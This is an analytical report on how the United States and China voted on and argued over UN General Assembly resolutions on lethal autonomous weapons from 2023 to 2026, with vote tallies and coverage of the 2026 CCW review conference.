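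The United States still thought existing humanitarian law was enough to govern autonomous weapons. China saw "considerable uncertainty" about this, and asked whether these weapons could distinguish between targets and make proportionate decisions on a battlefield. The United States considers this the wrong question because those judgements are the commander's to make.

The two countries also disagreed about definitions. China wanted to settle the weapons' key elements and technical characteristics first. The United States had long considered a working definition unnecessary because humanitarian law applies to every weapon. By 2024 it acknowledged that delegations expected different outcomes because they had not agreed on which weapons they were discussing. But it still did not want to define the weapons by technical criteria, which new technology could make obsolete. It compared such criteria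 to whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel, which is irrelevant to the law of war.

China's test for unacceptable weapons includes such a criterion, the ability to learn and develop beyond human expectations. So although both governments preferred the GGE, they would have had trouble agreeing there on the definition China wanted before a treaty.

In July 2024, the Secretary-General concluded that there was a "strong sense that time is running out" for preventive action and again called for a treaty by 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*.

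### The second resolution, in 2024

Austria and its co-sponsors returned that autumn with a longer draft, L.77, which became resolution 79/62. The main addition was two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states, international organisations, the Red Cross and civil society. The Assembly also:

- added international criminal law to the law that applies to autonomous weapons;
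- noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls for states to conclude negotiations on a treaty; and
- called on the GGE to finish its work preferably by the end of 2025, a year early.

The sponsors meant the consultations to support the GGE's mandate, not compete with it. The resolution invited the GGE's chair to brief the consultations and called for them to follow one of the group's meetings if possible. Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not launch treaty negotiations. It blamed a small number of "highly-militarised states", which it did not name, for demanding changes that narrowed the text.

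The First Committee approved L.77 on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The plenary vote on 2 December was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States again voted in favour and China again abstained. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), both explained their votes in the committee, the United States on behalf of a group of states.

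The same list gives totals for nineteen committee votes on individual paragraphs. The paragraph setting up two days of talks in New York had the least support, with 131 in favour, 4 against and 20 abstentions. The paragraph on the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty had slightly more, with 135 in favour, 2 against and 19 abstentions. A paragraph on the need for a comprehensive and inclusive approach had 148 votes in favour and none against.

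American support was consistent with the US submission that spring. The consultations would be open to every state and would involve no negotiations, so they were not the kind of parallel process the United States had feared. For China, they were another step towards the new discussions it had objected to in 2023. The Chinese Foreign Ministry had repeated in October that the CCW was the most appropriate forum. The Assembly also kept the wording China had objected to, again affirming that international law applies to "autonomous weapons systems", without "lethal".

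Another vote that autumn supports China's claim that its concern was the forum for these particular weapons, since China evidently did not object to every discussion of military AI in the Assembly. In draft L.43, on military AI in general, the Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, but with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems. The committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, and the United Nations reported that China was not among the eight states that opposed it or abstained.

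The group of states abstaining with China on autonomous weapons changed between the plenary votes of 2023 and 2024. India went from voting against to abstaining, and North Korea did the reverse. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine voted in favour in 2023 but abstained in 2024. Poland had co-sponsored the American-led draft articles in Geneva in 2023, but in 2024 it abstained on a resolution that the United States supported.

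## The United States withdraws its support, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 UN members met in New York for two days of informal consultations, which the General Assembly had requested in its 2024 resolution. The United States had voted for that resolution, but in November 2025 its delegate told the First Committee that the consultations "were not helpful" (United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025)). Russia's delegate was more specific, saying that a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions (United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025)).

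The American complaint was a change, since the United States had been willing to accept this format in 2024. China did not mention the consultations when it explained its vote in November 2025, but it asked states to avoid "any disruption" to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and abstained on the paragraph that referred to the consultations.

### What the 2025 resolution asked for

Austria and twenty other states submitted a third resolution, draft L.41, on 14 October 2025. It became resolution 80/57. In its third operative paragraph, the Assembly called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly also encouraged states to hold further exchanges, and it placed the subject on its agenda for 2026.

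The Assembly set no date for negotiations and did not say that their result should be binding. Stop Killer Robots called the resolution "a modest approach" and was disappointed, as it had been in 2024, that it did not launch talks on a treaty.

The main dispute was over the words "future negotiations". The GGE's mandate left the nature of the instrument open and did not mention negotiations. Israel's delegate said that the new wording "insinuates" that the group's work would lead to discussions on a legal framework, and Russia's delegate called it an attempt to revise the mandate. The sponsors could reply that governments also negotiate non-binding texts, so the phrase left the nature of the result open. India, which had voted against the first resolution and abstained on the second, voted in favour this time. It thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns, but also stressed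 that the mandate did not prejudge the outcome.

### The American vote and the reasons given for it

The committee was due to vote on L.41 on 4 November 2025, but the chair postponed the vote after Austria noticed at short notice that editing had introduced errors into two preambular paragraphs. Although the vote had not taken place, the American delegate gave the explanation of vote that day and said that the United States had "voted against" the draft.

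The delegate began with support for the GGE. The United States wanted the group to fulfil its mandate and the CCW parties to reach consensus on "a future instrument and other measures", and said that this was why it opposed L.41. It gave three objections:

- The language of preambular paragraph 7 and operative paragraph 3, the one on future negotiations, did not reflect what states had agreed in the CCW.
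- The resolution endorsed the New York consultations.
- The Assembly would take up the subject again in 2026, before anyone knew the outcome of that year's CCW review conference.

The objection to operative paragraph 3 has a basis in the text. In the 2024 resolution, which the United States supported, the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty. In 2025 the Assembly itself named negotiations as the next step, which commits it to more than noting someone else's call. The objection to the agenda is weaker, because in 2023 the United States voted for a paragraph that put the subject on the following year's agenda.

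The committee approved L.41 on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025). The plenary adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted against it, along with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China abstained, along with Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

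### The separate votes on paragraphs

As in 2023, the committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs and kept them all. China told the committee that it had abstained on all of them. Russia announced its votes in advance. The table shows eight of the eleven votes.

| Paragraph | Content | Russia's announced vote | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble 1 | Recalls the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 | Against | 144–1–9 |
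| Preamble 2 | International law, including human rights law, applies | Abstain | 140–0–9 |
| Preamble 3 | Serious challenges and concerns | Abstain | 144–0–8 |
| Preamble 4 | Dangers to peace and security, such as an arms race, miscalculation and proliferation | Abstain | 133–0–8 |
| Preamble 9 | Participation of civil society, scientists and industry | Abstain | 142–0–8 |
| Preamble 12 | The New York consultations | Abstain | 137–1–15 |
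| Operative 3 | Complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | Against | 135–5–13 |
| Operative 4 | Place on the next year's agenda | Against | 140–4–8 |

The chair read out only totals, which give some evidence of how the United States voted. No state, including the United States, voted against the paragraphs on international law, on challenges and concerns, or on dangers to peace. If Russia voted as it had announced, it cast the only vote against recalling the earlier resolutions, so the United States did not vote against mentioning two texts it had supported. At least one state other than Russia voted against the paragraph on the New York consultations. The United States may have done so, given what its delegate said about the consultations, but four other states were probably also voting against parts of the draft.

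Operative paragraph 3 drew more votes against than any other paragraph. No delegation asked for a separate vote on preambular paragraph 7, the other paragraph that the United States singled out.

### The allies who did not follow

The United Kingdom made a joint statement on L.41 for fifteen states, including every sponsor of the American-led draft articles in Geneva except the United States. They said any negotiations must take place within the CCW and "must not prejudge the nature of their outcome". These concerns were much the same as the American ones, but the fifteen also welcomed the resolution's support for the GGE and thanked Austria for its constructive engagement. In the plenary, none of them voted against the resolution, and only Poland and Türkiye abstained.

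Some allies moved the other way. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine abstained in 2024, when the United States voted in favour, but none of them abstained in 2025, when it voted against. A preference for the CCW and a worry about prejudging the outcome do not fully explain the American vote, since governments with the same reservations did not oppose the text.

### Reasons that Washington did not give

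The most obvious explanation is the change of government from Joe Biden's administration, which cast the votes in 2023 and 2024, to Donald Trump's, which cast the vote in 2025. The American delegate did not cite this as a reason for opposing L.41, so the explanation is an inference, but other votes in the same session support it.

The United States was the only country to vote against the report of the UN Disarmament Commission, which 168 states supported. Its delegate said the commission was "stuck in a state of paralysis". The United States also cast the only vote against a resolution on environmental norms in arms control, and it abstained on plans for a special session on disarmament on the grounds that more expensive meetings without tangible results were not needed. The delegate described a "back to the basics" approach to multilateral institutions. Given this view of UN meetings, the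 United States had little reason to welcome two days of consultations and another year on the agenda.

On the same day that it explained its opposition to L.41, the United States said it was "proud to strongly support" the CCW and urged its parties to reach a consensus outcome in 2026. Impatience with UN meetings therefore does not fully explain its opposition. The United States had turned against the Assembly's role in the subject but still supported the CCW, where it could block a decision.

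### China abstains again

China explained its position immediately after the committee vote. It called the CCW the appropriate forum, welcomed the GGE's recent progress and said the priority was to stay focused on that process. It repeated its complaint that the text overlooked lethality, and said this omission broadened the discussion and would "only complicate this issue".

China made the same arguments as in 2023 but applied them to more of the text. In 2023 it voted for one paragraph, on the serious concerns that new military technologies raise. In 2025 it also abstained on the paragraph about serious challenges and concerns, and gave no separate reason.

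China's position on negotiations was almost the opposite of the American one. Its delegate said that states should agree on the defining characteristics of these weapons "and negotiate a legally binding international instrument on that basis". Unlike Israel, Russia and the United States, China did not complain that operative paragraph 3 prejudged the result. China might also have accepted the paragraph's order, which put the content first and negotiations later. But a set of elements is not necessarily the definition that China wanted, and the request again came from the Assembly.

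The UN library's catalogue entry for resolution 80/57 almost certainly errs in listing China and Russia among the additional sponsors. Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained, and neither appears among the sponsors of the original draft. The names in the entry come from the record of the meeting before the one at which the Assembly voted.

### The resolution on military AI

That autumn, the United States also opposed a resolution on artificial intelligence in the military domain, and gave much broader reasons for doing so. The Netherlands and South Korea first put forward a text on this subject in 2024, and it became resolution 79/239. Eight states opposed that text or abstained on it in committee, but neither the United States nor China was among them. The 2025 version, draft L.46, became resolution 80/58.

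L.46 provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to all states and followed by a factual summary. The secretariat estimated the extra cost at less than $80,000. The American delegate nevertheless said that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI and over American forces. The delegate said that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", and that the United States would discuss military AI with other countries, but outside the UN.

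Three days of talks are far from centralised control, but the United States worried about where they might lead. The Dutch delegate had described a "gradual step by step approach", though without "a fixed endpoint". Russia voted against the same text, but because it thought the sponsors were promoting an exclusively Western idea of "responsible use", a phrase close to the title of the American Political Declaration of 2023.

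The plenary adopted L.46 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. China was not listed as opposing or abstaining. Since it took part in the vote on autonomous weapons at the same meeting, it very probably voted in favour.

The American delegate did not use the argument about UN control of AI against L.41. It would have been harder to make there, because the sponsors of L.41 asked to continue the work in the CCW, as the United States wanted. The delegate also rejected any reference to human rights law in L.46, but no state voted against the same reference in L.41 when the committee reached it that afternoon.

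### The text and the vote of 2026

The GGE had been working from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised as the talks went on. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on that text. A year later the number had risen to 70.

AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported agreement on 5 September 2026. Because the GGE works by consensus, neither the United States nor China can have blocked the text. Their consent does not show what either country asked for or gave up in the drafting, and it did not settle whether the result should be binding.

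The First Committee voted on a fourth resolution in late October, shortly before the review conference. The United States had already complained about this timing. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states voted in favour, seven more than in the committee a year earlier. This total does not show how the United States or China voted. In each of the three previous years, the plenary took the final vote in December.

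### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the GGE's work. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 states to move towards negotiating a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). This was consistent with its earlier positions. It had suggested a non-binding code of conduct in 2021, and when it spoke of "a future instrument" in 2025, it did not say that the instrument should be binding. But the proposal went further than its 2025 objection to L.41, which was that the Assembly was prejudging the outcome of the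 Geneva talks. A path that could end only in a non-binding agreement would also have prejudged the outcome, by ruling out a binding one.

The parties agreed on 21 November to develop rules over the next two years, until 2028, and left open whether these would be legally binding. The United States got neither the five years it wanted nor a guarantee that the rules would be voluntary. Supporters of a treaty did not get a commitment to a binding text either, and they lost the word "negotiate", which Russia had refused to accept. States had already disagreed over the phrase "future negotiations" in New York a year earlier, and when the subject returned to Geneva, the consensus rule let the objectors prevail.

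The broadcaster CNA, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), attributed the weakened outcome to opposition from large arms-producing nations such as the United States and Russia. It did not single out China, but that is weak evidence that China argued for anything stronger. An American plan for a non-binding agreement conflicted with China's stated goal of a binding one. The two-year mandate fit that goal more easily, because it leaves room for both a treaty and the agreed definition that China wants first.
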